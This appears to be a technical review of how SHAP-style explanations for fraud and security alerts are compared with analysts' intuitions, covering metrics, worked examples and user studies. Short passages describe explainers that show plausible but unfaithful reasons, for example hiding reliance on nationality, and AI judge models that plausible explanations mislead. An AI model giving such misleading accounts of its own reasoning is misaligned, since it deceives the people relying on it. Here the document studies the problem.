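The questions should concern the particular alert. *Evaluation of the Need for Intensive Care in Children With Pneumonia* compared a model's overall SHAP ranking with three physicians' average ratings of clinical features on a five-point scale. That can show whether the physicians and the model rank features similarly for pneumonia in general. But an investigator's list explains a single alert, and a feature that usually matters may be irrelevant to it. An importance rating also leaves out direction. An analyst may consider a ten-year-old account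 very important because it counts in the customer's favour, so the form needs both positive and negative ratings.

### Putting both lists in the same terms

Investigators rarely think in column names. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a model that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. One of its features is `txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum`, which means a spike in incoming money compared with the account's longer-term baseline. An analyst who writes "unusual deposits this week" has probably named that feature, but a program that compares words would find no match. Someone has to decide which phrases count as which features, preferably before seeing the SHAP list, because it is easy to match them too generously afterwards.

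One phrase may also cover several features. *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) presents software that groups network traffic features and translates the groups into security analysts' terms. The groups can overlap. Researchers who compare them should have the software calculate each group's share directly instead of adding up the members' shares.

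*The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) notes that even specialists can find it hard to specify mathematically which features matter when there are very many. The researchers worked with experts in cosmology, psychology and medicine to score how well groups of features align with expert knowledge, and found that popular explanation methods scored poorly. Payment data are easier, since most columns already have a meaning an analyst would recognise.

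Investigators also use evidence that the model never had, such as a phone call to the customer. It is fairer to report reasons based on this evidence separately, because ignoring them overstates the match, and counting them as misses treats a gap in the model's data as a fault in the explanation.

### One alert, several verdicts

Suppose an analyst rates each feature of an alert from −2 (a strong sign of an honest customer) to +2 (a strong sign of fraud) before seeing the SHAP values.

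| Feature | SHAP value | Analyst's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Device | +0.30 | +1 |
| Amount | +0.12 | +2 |
| Account age | −0.08 | −2 |
| Hour | +0.03 | 0 |
| Country | +0.02 | +2 |

The three features with the largest absolute SHAP values are the device, the amount and the account age. The analyst's top three are the amount, the account age and the country, so the two lists share two features. The signs agree for all four features that the analyst gave a sign.

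A rank correlation compares the two orders in full. SHAP ranks the features from most to least suspicious, 1 to 5: device, amount, hour, country, account age. The analyst ranks amount and country joint first (1.5 each), then device (3), hour (4) and account age (5). Spearman's correlation, which is the correlation between these two sets of ranks, is 0.41 on the same scale of −1 to 1 as Kendall's tau.

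If we rank the features by size alone, ignoring their signs, the correlation falls to −0.11. The signed correlation is higher because both lists put account age at the honest end. The unsigned correlation is low mostly because the analyst ranks country above device, while SHAP ranks device above country.

| Measure | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the top three | 2 of 3 | A random list would share 1.8 on average |
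| Matching signs, where the analyst gave one | 4 of 4 | Calling every feature suspicious would get 3 of 4 |
| Pairs in the same order of size, leaving out ties | 3 of 7 | A random order would get 3.5 on average |
| Rank correlation, with signs | 0.41 | A random order would average 0 |
| Rank correlation, sizes only | −0.11 | A random order would average 0 |

A researcher could truthfully report either perfect agreement on signs or slightly negative agreement on importance. None of these results is strong evidence for a single alert with five features. Shuffling the analyst's ratings would produce a signed correlation of at least 0.41 a quarter of the time. An overlap of two out of three would be much stronger evidence with 54 features, where a random list of three would share only 0.17 features on average.

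Krishna and colleagues designed several of these measures to compare two explainers. Their version of sign agreement is stricter than the one in the table. It counts a feature only if it is in both top lists with the same sign, which gives 2 of 3 here. They also suggest comparing the order of only the features the user cares about. That would suit a fraud team whose analysts always want to know whether the device matters more than the address.

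Comparing long lists can exaggerate agreement, which is the opposite of the problem with short ones. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares the SHAP rankings of different models over 47 features. The full rankings had correlations of 0.83 to 0.98, mainly because most of the features barely mattered in any of the models. The average overlap of their top fives (shared features divided by all the features in the two lists combined) was only 0.44, about what two lists get if they share three of five. An analyst's ranking and an explainer's could likewise seem to agree closely because both place the same 40 features near the bottom.

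A weighted rank correlation reduces this effect by giving more weight to the ends of the list. In the example, doubling the weight of SHAP's most positive and most negative features, the device and the account age, raises the signed correlation from 0.41 to 0.52. The choice of weights can also change the result, so researchers should fix them in advance. The best measure is usually the one closest to what the analyst will see. If the screen shows three coloured bars, the overlap and signs of the top three features matter more than the order of the others.

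In Tallinn, Kalakoti and colleagues gave each explainer a "reliability" score, the share of the analysts' five chosen features, such as how often a detection rule fires, that were in the explainer's top five. The average was 47% for SHAP and 68% for DeepLIFT, or about 2.4 and 3.4 of the five. The model had roughly 40 features, so a random list of five would contain fewer than one of the analysts' choices on average. Both scores are well above chance, but the study's description of the match as strong overstates SHAP's result. The analysts' list was also the same for every alert, so an explainer would score lower for correctly reporting an unusual reason for an unusual alert.

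Kalakoti and colleagues also calculated the share of the total attribution that fell on the analysts' five features. For DeepLIFT it averaged 0.78 with a standard deviation of 25, which is impossible for a share between 0 and 1. The formula adds positive and negative attributions, which can nearly cancel, and dividing by a total close to zero gives enormous numbers. In the worked example, the analyst's top three features account for 15% of the SHAP total with signs kept and 40% with absolute values.

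### How closely do investigators agree with each other?

A correlation of 0.41 might be as high as one analyst would get with another. Suppose a second analyst rates the same alert +2 for the device, +1 for the amount, −1 for the account age, 0 for the hour and +1 for the country. The signed rank correlation between the two analysts is 0.68. SHAP's correlation with the second analyst is 0.82, so its average over both is 0.62. On this alert, SHAP is nearly as close to the analysts as they are to each other, which a comparison with only the first analyst would not have shown.

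*Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* found that nurses differed widely in how they weighted the same signs, such as heart rate and temperature, when judging patients' risk. Fraud analysts may differ less because they share rules and training, but that isn't a safe assumption. Participants in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* said the quality of security reports varied between analysts even when standard formats existed.

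Averaging several investigators' ratings evens out their quirks, so an explanation can match the average more closely than it matches most of the investigators. A fair test compares each investigator with the average of the others, then compares SHAP with those same averages. This requires several people to rate every alert, which is expensive when they are professionals.

### Two experiments with students

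In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) measured how well the reasons matched people's own and also tested people's decisions. The same team designed the display of similar past cases described earlier. Students judged whether a model's positive predictions were true or false. The predictions were about income and school grades, topics chosen so that students would have some idea which reasons were sensible.

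The first experiment involved 102 undergraduates on an introductory machine-learning course. Each alert described a person whom a random forest had used five features to classify as earning more than $50,000 a year. The students judged ten alerts from the feature values and the model's confidence, then judged each one again with a SHAP chart added. They were right 59% of the time without the chart and 61% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

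A non-significant difference like that can mean that the experiment was too small, so the researchers added an equivalence test. They treated any difference under 5 percentage points as too small to matter, then tested separately whether the charts lowered accuracy by at least 5 points and whether they raised it by at least 5. The data ruled out both, which is better evidence against a large effect than a non-significant difference alone. A fraud team might still care about a gain of 3 points. The test also treated 978 pairs of answers as independent, although each student supplied about ten, so the result may be somewhat less certain than it appears. The chart always came second, so some students may have stuck to an answer they had already given.

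The students also rated their mental effort on a nine-point scale for a separate set of ten alerts. The averages were 4.81 with SHAP and 4.74 without, and a second equivalence test ruled out a difference of half a point. This result is weaker because every student saw the same five alerts with charts and the other five without, so a difference in difficulty could have hidden an effect. The researchers also left out two of the alerts with charts because they took much less effort than the rest, and those may have been the ones where the charts helped.

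For the second experiment, Weerts and colleagues changed the design to measure in advance how well the explanations matched people's intuition. The model predicted whether pupils at two Portuguese schools would pass mathematics, using 13 features such as absences and previous failures. In a pretest, 20 students each reviewed ten cases and said how much more or less likely each feature value made the predicted result. The researchers compared these answers with the SHAP values using a rank correlation that accounted for signs and gave more weight to the top and bottom ranks.

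For most cases, the average correlation was above 0.20, which the researchers call strong agreement. That is a low threshold, and they don't report how well the students agreed with one another. A correlation of 0.20 for SHAP would be excellent if two students typically had a correlation of 0.25, but poor if they typically had one of 0.70.

The main test had 57 participants, mostly graduate students in computer science or data science. One group saw SHAP charts for half the alerts, and the other group saw them for the other half, so the researchers could compare answers to the same alert with and without an explanation. They then fitted a statistical model to predict whether an answer was correct from whether the chart was present, how well SHAP matched intuition on that alert, and the interaction between the two.

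| Term | Estimate (log-odds) | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart present | 0.12 | −0.71 to 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Match with intuition | −7.17 | −13.47 to −0.87 | 0.026 |
| Interaction | 0.70 | −1.98 to 3.38 | 0.61 |

The estimate for match has a p-value of 0.026, which does not meet the threshold of 0.005 that the researchers had set to allow for the number of tests they were running. Taken literally, the estimate means that if the correlation were 0.1 higher, someone with a 60% chance of answering correctly would have about a 42% chance instead.

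Even a much smaller p-value would not show that matching explanations mislead people. Match was a property of the alert, and the estimate also includes participants who judged that alert without a chart. The written answers covered only 14 alerts, so a few difficult alerts that happened to have a high match could explain the result.

The interaction term estimates how much more a chart helps when it matches intuition. Its interval runs from clearly negative to clearly positive, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a matching explanation is more helpful, more harmful or no different. The interval for the effect of the chart itself is also wide, running from about 42% to 80% accuracy for someone who would otherwise be right 60% of the time. The evidence that SHAP made little difference to accuracy therefore comes almost entirely from the first experiment.

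### How the charts changed what people wrote

Participants in the second experiment also explained each answer. The researchers looked for words whose frequency differed by more than 20 percentage points between the two conditions, then read the answers that contained them. For five of the 14 alerts, the chart seemed to have changed participants' reasoning.

| Feature mentioned | SHAP value | Without the chart | With the chart |
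|---|---|---|---|
| Absences | 0.08 | 2 of 20 | 11 of 29 |
| Previous failure | 0.05 | 5 of 20 | 11 of 25 |
| Plans for higher education | −0.08 | 1 of 17 | 8 of 27 |
| Absences (another pupil) | 0.04 | 3 of 30 | 8 of 22 |
| Paid mathematics classes | −0.01 | 1 of 28 | 4 of 16 |

The researchers conclude that large SHAP values can draw attention to facts people would otherwise overlook. They found no case where the chart made people stop mentioning a feature. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since the researchers picked the biggest from many words, and a SHAP value of −0.01 is small. Participants sometimes mentioned a feature only to disagree with its SHAP value.

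These shifts are a good reason to collect investigators' reasons before showing them the chart. On the alert in the top row, 38% of people who saw the chart named absences, compared with 10% of those who hadn't. If a researcher had asked for reasons alongside the chart, the chart would have caused much of the apparent match.

In the first experiment, the students discussed their results in groups and wrote 22 reports, in which they cited the feature values most often and the model's confidence next. They generally treated an intuitive SHAP chart as support for the prediction and mentally adjusted the confidence when a chart seemed counter-intuitive. They wrote the reports afterwards, though, so they may not have described what they did at the time.

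The students in the study had studied SHAP, so they were probably better than most investigators at reading the charts and worse at noticing what is odd about an alert. They also had no customer history to check and no queue to clear. The study is useful mainly for its method, which a bank could repeat with its own analysts and alerts.

### Turning fraud analysts' ratings into a score

For *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked three fraud analysts from the online merchant's experiment to fill in a spreadsheet. It had a row for each of a transaction's 112 features and a column for each possible reason for a decision, such as a suspicious address. For each reason, the analysts rated every feature from 0 (unimportant) to 4 (most important).

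The researchers converted the ratings into an alignment score. They scored each transaction by averaging the analysts' ratings of the six features in its explanation, using the ratings for the reason recorded for that transaction. For example, if the six features have ratings of 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0, the transaction scores 2. If several reasons applied to a transaction, the researchers used the one that gave the highest score. They then averaged the scores over all the transactions.

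They wanted the score for testing simulated user studies, since experiments with analysts are expensive. In these studies, a second machine-learning model stands in for the analyst. It receives the transaction, the fraud model's score and the explanation, and learns to predict fraud from them. If an explanation contains useful information, the stand-in should make better decisions with it. The researchers trained each stand-in on 1,000 transactions and tested it on another 500.

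The stand-ins did about equally well with every explainer. Their percent dollar regret, a measure of lost revenue, ranged from 7.1% to 10.3%, compared with 9.7% for a stand-in with no explanation, and the margins of error overlapped. The researchers then removed the transaction, so the stand-ins had only the score and the six features. If they did about as well without it, analysts might be able to read six features instead of 112. The alignment score was a first check on whether analysts normally use those features.

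| Explainer | Alignment, fraud | Alignment, legitimate | Regret with the transaction | Regret without it | Different features used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 2.21 | 1.28 | 7.1% | 7.2% | 104 |
| TreeSHAP | 2.15 | 1.22 | 8.1% | 9.7% | 89 |
| LIME | 2.05 | 1.22 | 10.3% | 15.2% | 31 |

LIME had the lowest alignment for fraud, and its stand-in's performance fell the most when the transaction was removed. Martin and colleagues suggest that both happened because LIME kept listing the same features, which gives little information about any one transaction. That is plausible, but three explainers would rank in the same order on two measures one time in six by chance, and the 90% intervals for the fraud alignment scores overlap.

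A score of 2.15 out of 4 is also hard to judge, because the researchers don't give the score for six random features, and choosing the most favourable reason pushes every score up. The formula ignores the sign and size of each attribution, so reversing every bar in the chart would leave the score unchanged. The analysts explained that scores for legitimate payments are low because no feature stands out when nothing is wrong. This is a problem for any measure of how well the reasons match an investigator's, since most payments in the merchant's review band are legitimate.

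The stand-ins did not imitate individual analysts well. The researchers measured how well a stand-in's output separated the payments that analysts considered fraudulent from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results ranged from 0.68 to 0.73, no better overall than the fraud model's score alone. A simulated study may help a team discard an explainer that provides little information, but it can't replace asking analysts what they think.

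### Are an investigator's stated reasons a sound standard?

All these measures treat the investigator's reasons as the standard, so an explanation that disagrees with them scores lower. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested how good such reasons are. In April 2025, twelve full-time analysts at a European security operations centre reviewed six cases built from real alerts at their workplace. They had half an hour and their usual tools, but no AI assistance. For each case, they decided whether the alert was true or false and wrote why.

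The analysts made the right decision in 60 of 72 reviews, or 83%, but the researchers accepted their reason in only 22 of those 60. In 35, the reason was wrong or too vague, and in three the analyst gave none. The results for individual cases show how large the gap between right decisions and accepted reasons could be. These results add up to 23 accepted reasons, not 22.

| Alert | Right decision (of 12) | Right reason |
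|---|---|---|
| Scheduled security scan of the network | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' traffic that a firewall rule allowed | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with a server that controls malware | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated Wi-Fi traffic that looked malicious | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script that security software had quarantined | 10 | 4 |

Analysts did best at explaining the scan, where the asset database identified the machine responsible. Almost everyone recognised the developers' traffic as harmless, but only one person could say why. Some said it just felt normal. If a SHAP list had correctly pointed to the firewall rule, it would have differed from nearly all of their explanations.

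Participants' experience and confidence did not indicate whose reasons to trust. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest explanations, and another with little confidence in their ability gave several good ones. The best performers checked several log fields against the asset database. A bank would not necessarily get a better standard by asking only its most senior analysts to set it.

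Part of the gap reflects strict marking. The researchers accepted a reason if it showed an understanding of the alert or would help another analyst, but never if it came with a wrong decision. They rejected the true statement that the security software had recognised a tool as malicious, because it could apply to any such alert. Three reviewers agreed on 82% of their judgments before discussing the rest. The correct answer was also sometimes debatable. The researchers classify the Windows case as a false alarm, but in a footnote they call it a true alarm because that machine should never have produced such traffic.

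Moosmann and colleagues also accept that some analysts may have known the reason but expressed it badly. The analysts had about five minutes for each case, which most said was too little. The study compared what they wrote with the true cause of the alert, not with what they were thinking, so it can't separate poor understanding from poor writing. It included twelve people at one centre, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

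Even so, the results count against treating analysts' reasons as the correct explanation, as Kalakoti and colleagues did when they called their overlap measure "reliability". The results matter less to someone who only wants to know whether an explanation will seem familiar to analysts, because an explanation can seem familiar even when it matches a mistaken intuition. Researchers who want to know more can compare the model's reasons and the analyst's reasons with the true cause of each alert, once somebody has established it.

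Written reasons can also leave out part of the analyst's thinking. Security staff in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* said that reports often don't record how the analyst considered other possibilities, such as a false positive. A SHAP list includes evidence on both sides, so comparing it with a report that gives only one side will understate the match. A form with a field for the best evidence against the decision would help.

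Instead of asking people for their reasons, a researcher can infer them from decisions. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use* describes how to do this with doctors. The researcher varies the facts across a series of invented cases, then fits a regression to see which facts change the doctor's judgment and by how much. Suppose a fraud analyst reviews 80 invented alerts in which the device and the country vary independently. The analyst rejects 28 of the 40 alerts with a new device and 12 of the 40 with a familiar one, but rejects 20 of the 40 with a new country and 20 of the 40 with a familiar one. The device matters to this analyst, and the country on its own does not, even if the analyst rated it +2.

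The regression predicts decisions, but according to the same protocol, it doesn't necessarily show what the person was thinking. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* uses both methods. Participants choose between options that differ in several attributes and report how much weight they believe they gave each one, and the researchers compare those reports with weights fitted to the choices. A fraud team could do the same, but varying all 54 features would require far too many invented alerts. Varying only the five or six features that analysts mention most, and keeping the rest at ordinary values, would be more practical.

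## What follows when an explanation agrees or clashes with intuition?

People often recommend SHAP on the grounds that it fits human intuition. That claim goes back to a few small online studies in which people divided credit for the output of a model they could see in full. An investigator's intuition is instead about which payments are fraudulent, and a list of reasons can fit that intuition even when the alert is a false alarm.

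### Where the claim about SHAP comes from

Lundberg and Lee ran the first two studies with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In one, 30 people read about a sickness score that was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for anyone else. They divided the score of 2 between the two symptoms, and SHAP gives each symptom 1. In the other, another 52 people divided $5 among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and won the money because the best of them got 5 right. Shapley's rule gives the men $3, $2 and nothing. The second man's $2 is the average of the $4 he adds if he comes before the first man and the nothing he adds if he comes after. The most common human answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

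Lundberg, Erion and Lee then showed 34 people the fever-and-cough tree described earlier, in which having both symptoms raises a patient's risk from an average of 20 to 80. The most common answer split the 60 points equally, as SHAP does. A smaller group gave more points to fever, and an even smaller group gave more to cough, as the Saabas method does. In a later study by Lundberg and colleagues, 33 people explained three patients' scores under each of four simple models. Shapley-based methods matched the consensus in all 12 cases.

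Those 12 cases were simple. In four, the patient had neither of the symptoms that the model used, so there was no credit to divide. In another four, only the cough counted. In the last four, the patient had both symptoms and the model treated them identically. A method could match every answer by ignoring irrelevant features and splitting credit equally between interchangeable ones. The prize money is the only example in the three papers that calls for unequal shares between two contributors.

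Lundberg and Lee say their test assumes that a good explanation should agree with the explanations given by people who understand the model. That is reasonable for a model with two symptoms, but nobody understands a fraud model with a thousand trees in this way, and Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge that people can't easily explain most complex models. The toy models in the test also couldn't be wrong, because their output defined the sickness score. The starting point was usually obvious too, such as a healthy person, whereas Psychoula and colleagues noted that fraud has no such reference point.

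SHAP's way of sharing credit fits intuition best when a model adds up separate effects. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. SHAP splits the output equally between them, however different their values are. If the values are 10 and 0.2, the output is 2 and each feature gets 1.

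*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) soon repeated the claim without these limits. It compared SHAP with LIME using computed tests of consistency, then concluded that people should generally find SHAP easier to understand intuitively, and cited Lundberg and Lee's user study as consistent with that conclusion. Jacovi and Goldberg list Lundberg and Lee's paper among those that conflate faithfulness with plausibility.

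### Eight kinds of alert

*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) describes how faithfulness and plausibility together affect a user. For an alert, it also matters whether the model was right to flag the payment, so there are eight possible combinations.

| List of reasons | Fits intuition? | Payment | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
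| Faithful | Yes | Fraud | The model used a new device and a new country, and a thief has taken over the account | The analyst rejects the payment for a good reason |
| Faithful | Yes | Honest | The model used the same features, but the customer bought a phone on holiday | The analyst may turn away a good customer |
| Faithful | No | Fraud | The model used a screen width of 800 pixels, the default in a fraud ring's software | The analyst may dismiss a real fraud |
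| Faithful | No | Honest | The model used a missing birth date, caused by a faulty form | The analyst finds a fault in the model |
| Unfaithful | Yes | Fraud | The list shows a new device, but the model used the screen width | The decision is right and the record is false |
| Unfaithful | Yes | Honest | The list shows a distant shipping address, but the model used the customer's age | The analyst may turn away a good customer, and the bias stays hidden |
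| Unfaithful | No | Fraud | The list shows the hour of day, but the model used a new device | The analyst may dismiss a real fraud |
| Unfaithful | No | Honest | The list shows the hour of day, but the model used the holidaymaker's new phone | The decision is right, for the wrong reason |

An analyst can directly see only whether the list fits intuition. In either case, the list could belong to any of four rows.

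Although the screen width is a real signal, an analyst would probably take "screen width: 800" for a software bug, just like the missing birth date. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) notes that an unreasonable-looking explanation may point to a fault in the model or in the explanation method. The model may also have found something the analyst doesn't know. A data scientist can change the width and score the payment again to see whether the model used it, then look up how many past payments with that width were fraudulent.

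A familiar reason that the model never used is harder to catch, because investigators see no cause to check it. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives the example of an explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model doesn't use it. In the table, an analyst who checked the shipping address would find that it is far from the billing address, which would make the list more convincing.

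For the customer on holiday, the list is faithful and sensible, but the alert is still a false alarm. A better explainer would not help, because the analyst needs evidence from outside the model, such as a phone call or an earlier airline purchase.

### Using intuition to check the model

A SHAP list is computed from the model, so it can't show on its own where the model is wrong. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) show formally in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that, without assumptions about what people know of the task, explanations can help them understand what a model does but can't help them recognise its errors. An analyst who saw only "feature 12: +0.30" and "feature 31: +0.12" might learn to predict the score but would have no grounds for disputing it. Given the real feature names, the analyst could object that a missing birth date is no sign of fraud.

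People in their experiments agreed with a model's predictions more often when their intuitions about the task were removed, and also when the explanation was consistent with their intuitions. The researchers say this supports the theory but does not directly prove it. Agreeing more often when an explanation is intuitive improves decisions only if intuitive explanations tend to come with correct predictions.

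*TimeSHAP* (2020) describes a real bank's model for detecting account takeovers from sequences of events. The explanations emphasised a pattern of enrolment, login and transaction, which experts recognised as typical of takeovers. The explanations also gave weight to the customer's age, which suggested discrimination. This clash was useful because it led to a bias audit, which confirmed the concern.

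A model often can't fail when its explanation is checked against intuition, because matches count in its favour and clashes don't count against it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* describes fieldwork with a corporate data science team, where managers judged a model useful entirely because important features "matched business intuitions". When other features seemed counter-intuitive, a data scientist reminded the managers that models use "a lot of complex math".

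The check also depends on a faithful list. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, relays a warning that asking whether an explanation "looks reasonable" tests the model's accuracy, not the explanation's faithfulness. Data scientists therefore need to run the faithfulness tests first, because a bad model can look the same as a good one if its explanations are reasonable but unfaithful.

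### Making explanations easier to use

People can't use a faithful list they don't understand. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) includes plausibility among its criteria for explanations because people can more easily accept and interpret plausible ones. Users in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) found technically correct explanations unintelligible and asked for ones "linked to the care context". But an AI expert in the same study warned that a false explanation could be more dangerous in critical medical uses.

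A bank can often make a reason easier to understand without changing which features it shows. "Screen width: 800" means little to most analysts, but "this screen size appeared in 40 confirmed frauds last month" gives them a reason to care and a fact they can check. But if the bank replaced screen width with a more familiar feature, the list would no longer describe the model.

What seems sensible also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that technical language may convince a layperson while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning behind it. They argue for explanations that people can act on, but add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* distinguishes explanations that make sense to the user from those that agree with accepted professional knowledge. A junior analyst's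 approval shows only that the explanation makes sense to that analyst.

### Why match makes a bad target

The danger grows when a team chooses or trains an explainer to agree with people. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that people's prior knowledge is independent of the model. If a model works in an unfamiliar way, a metric that scores explanations by how well they match people's expectations will penalise an accurate explanation.

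Suppose the model flags 100 payments, 20 of them because of the screen width. For those 20, explainer A reports the screen width, while explainer B reports "new device" instead. If both give faithful and familiar reasons for the other 80, A is faithful on all 100 alerts but fits intuition on only 80, while B fits intuition on all 100 but is faithful on only 80. A team that chose the explainer that best fit its analysts' intuition would choose B and lose the 20 explanations that could have taught them something.

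*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* describes how training can produce the same result. Its example is a hypothetical system that classifies film reviews in two steps. A selector picks a few words, and a predictor then classifies the review from those words alone. The selector is trained to pick the words that people would pick. One review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting, but says the writer was disappointed that it was so short. The selector has learned that "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews, so it classifies the review as negative and passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which looks like a plausible reason. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the verdict positive.

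This explanation is faithful by the usual definition because "disappointed" is the only word the predictor saw, but the reader still learns nothing about the real reason. Similarly, a fraud explainer trained on analysts' written reasons could learn to show "distant shipping address" when the model had relied on nationality.

The example is fictional, but the paper also tested real systems of this type for hidden information. On one set of film reviews, a separate classifier received only the positions of the selected words. It recovered the system's verdict 52% to 63% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 50% for guessing. The positions therefore carried some information about the verdict, but this doesn't prove that the predictor used it.

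SHAP isn't trained on human reasons, so it has no such built-in incentive. A bank can still introduce one by trying several explainers or background distributions and keeping whichever its analysts like best.

### How intuition affects reliance on a model

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they used a model's predictions. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, and half guessed people's professions from online biographies. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then again with the model's help. Eight cases came with a LIME explanation of the important features. Each of the other eight came with two similar past cases, each shown with the model's prediction and the true answer. The researchers chose cases so that the model was right on 10 of the 16.

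| Result | Alone | Feature explanation | Similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Accuracy, professions | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |
| Kept a correct answer when the model was wrong | – | 13 of 31 | 24 of 38 |

Participants overrode the model when they had a strong view of the answer, when they disagreed with the features in the explanation, or when they saw signs that the prediction was unreliable. In 18 cases with feature explanations, they gave up a correct answer to follow a wrong prediction. In eight of these they said their own view was weak, in six they found the explanation agreeable, and in four they followed the model despite disagreeing with the explanation.

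Clashes also misled people. In six of the 95 cases where both the model and the participant had been right, participants with feature explanations switched to a wrong answer. They did so mainly because they disagreed with something in the explanation, such as the exact weight of a feature.

Explanations could also change the intuition itself. One participant saw medical words highlighted beside the prediction "professor", decided that the person could be a medical professor, and accepted the prediction.

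The study had no condition that showed predictions without explanations, so it can't show how much of the reliance came from the feature explanations and how much from the predictions. Comparing the two kinds of explanation is fairer because both came with predictions. But the similar cases also included their true answers, which gave participants evidence of the model's mistakes that a feature list doesn't provide. The researchers call their numerical results exploratory. Most participants had experience with machine learning, and none of the tasks required professional expertise.

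### When a sensible explanation is evidence of fraud

Suppose the merchant has 1,000 alerts, of which 150 (15%) are fraudulent. Analysts find the explanation sensible for 70% of the frauds and 60% of the false alarms, or 105 frauds and 510 false alarms. An alert with a sensible explanation therefore has a 17% chance (105 ÷ 615) of being fraudulent, only two percentage points higher than the 15% for all alerts.

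If s is the share of frauds with sensible explanations and t is the share of false alarms with them, the general formula is:

Chance of fraud = 0.15s ÷ (0.15s + 0.85t)

| Sensible for frauds | Sensible for false alarms | Chance of fraud if sensible | Chance of fraud if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 17% | 12% |
| 90% | 30% | 35% | 2% |
| 95% | 95% | 15% | 15% |

In the bottom row, the team has made nearly every explanation look sensible, so how sensible an explanation looks is no longer evidence about the payment.

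Whether this should change a decision depends on the merchant's costs, which are 3 times the payment's value for a missed fraud and 0.8 times for a blocked honest payment. Rejecting is cheaper once the chance of fraud exceeds 0.8 ÷ 3.8, or 21%. An analyst with no other evidence should therefore reject at 35% but approve at 17%. With the rates in the top row, the analyst should approve whether or not the explanation looks sensible.

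The explanation also has to give the analyst information that the score doesn't. If high-scoring alerts tend to have more striking features, an analyst who has already seen the score learns nothing more from a sensible list of features. A bank should therefore compare alerts with similar scores. Even an explanation that helps separate frauds from false alarms may not be faithful to the model, as Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system of highlighted words and punctuation showed.

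People also have to notice when an explanation suggests that a prediction is wrong. In the study by Chen, Liao and colleagues, some participants distrusted a prediction when the features for and against it nearly balanced. Such explanations accompanied 41 of the 78 decisions in which the model was wrong, but only 23 of the 130 in which it was right. The near balance was therefore a useful warning, but few participants mentioned it. A more obvious warning was a pair of similar cases that the model had got wrong, which appeared in 23 of the 78 decisions and none of the 130. Most participants who had started with the correct answer became eager to discredit the model when they saw these cases.

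*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found a similar problem in 14 AI models that judged answers to questions about images. Plausible explanations made the models accept more answers, both correct and incorrect, without clearly improving their ability to tell the two apart. The study tested AI models rather than human analysts, but its advice to report results separately for correct and incorrect answers also applies to a fraud team, because an overall rate of agreement would hide the problem.

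To measure the two rates, a bank could ask analysts who haven't seen the outcomes of past alerts to mark the explanations as sensible or not. It would need many alerts, because even with 1,000, the difference between rates of 70% and 60% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

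## Do explanations help fraud analysts make better decisions?

The most direct evidence comes from two experiments at the online merchant described earlier. In both, the same three professional analysts reviewed real payments from the merchant's review band. In the first experiment, they were somewhat more accurate with explanations than with the score alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the second, which was larger and closer to their normal work, explanations slowed the analysts down without reducing the merchant's losses, and lists of random or irrelevant features did about as well as real explanations.

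### Half the payments fraudulent

Jesus and colleagues tested analysts in three stages, showing them first only the payment data, then the data with the model's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation from LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest contributions, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it. All three explainers used the same format, so any difference between them would come from the content.

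| Condition | Payments | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Seconds per payment | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 | 0.41 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 | −0.02 |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 | 0.53 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 | 0.30 |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 | 0.15 |

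The score made the analysts about 25% faster but 11 percentage points less accurate. Half the payments were fraudulent, so their 51% accuracy was about what they would have got by approving everything. They rejected 25% of the fraudulent payments and 20% of the legitimate ones, so they hardly distinguished between the two.

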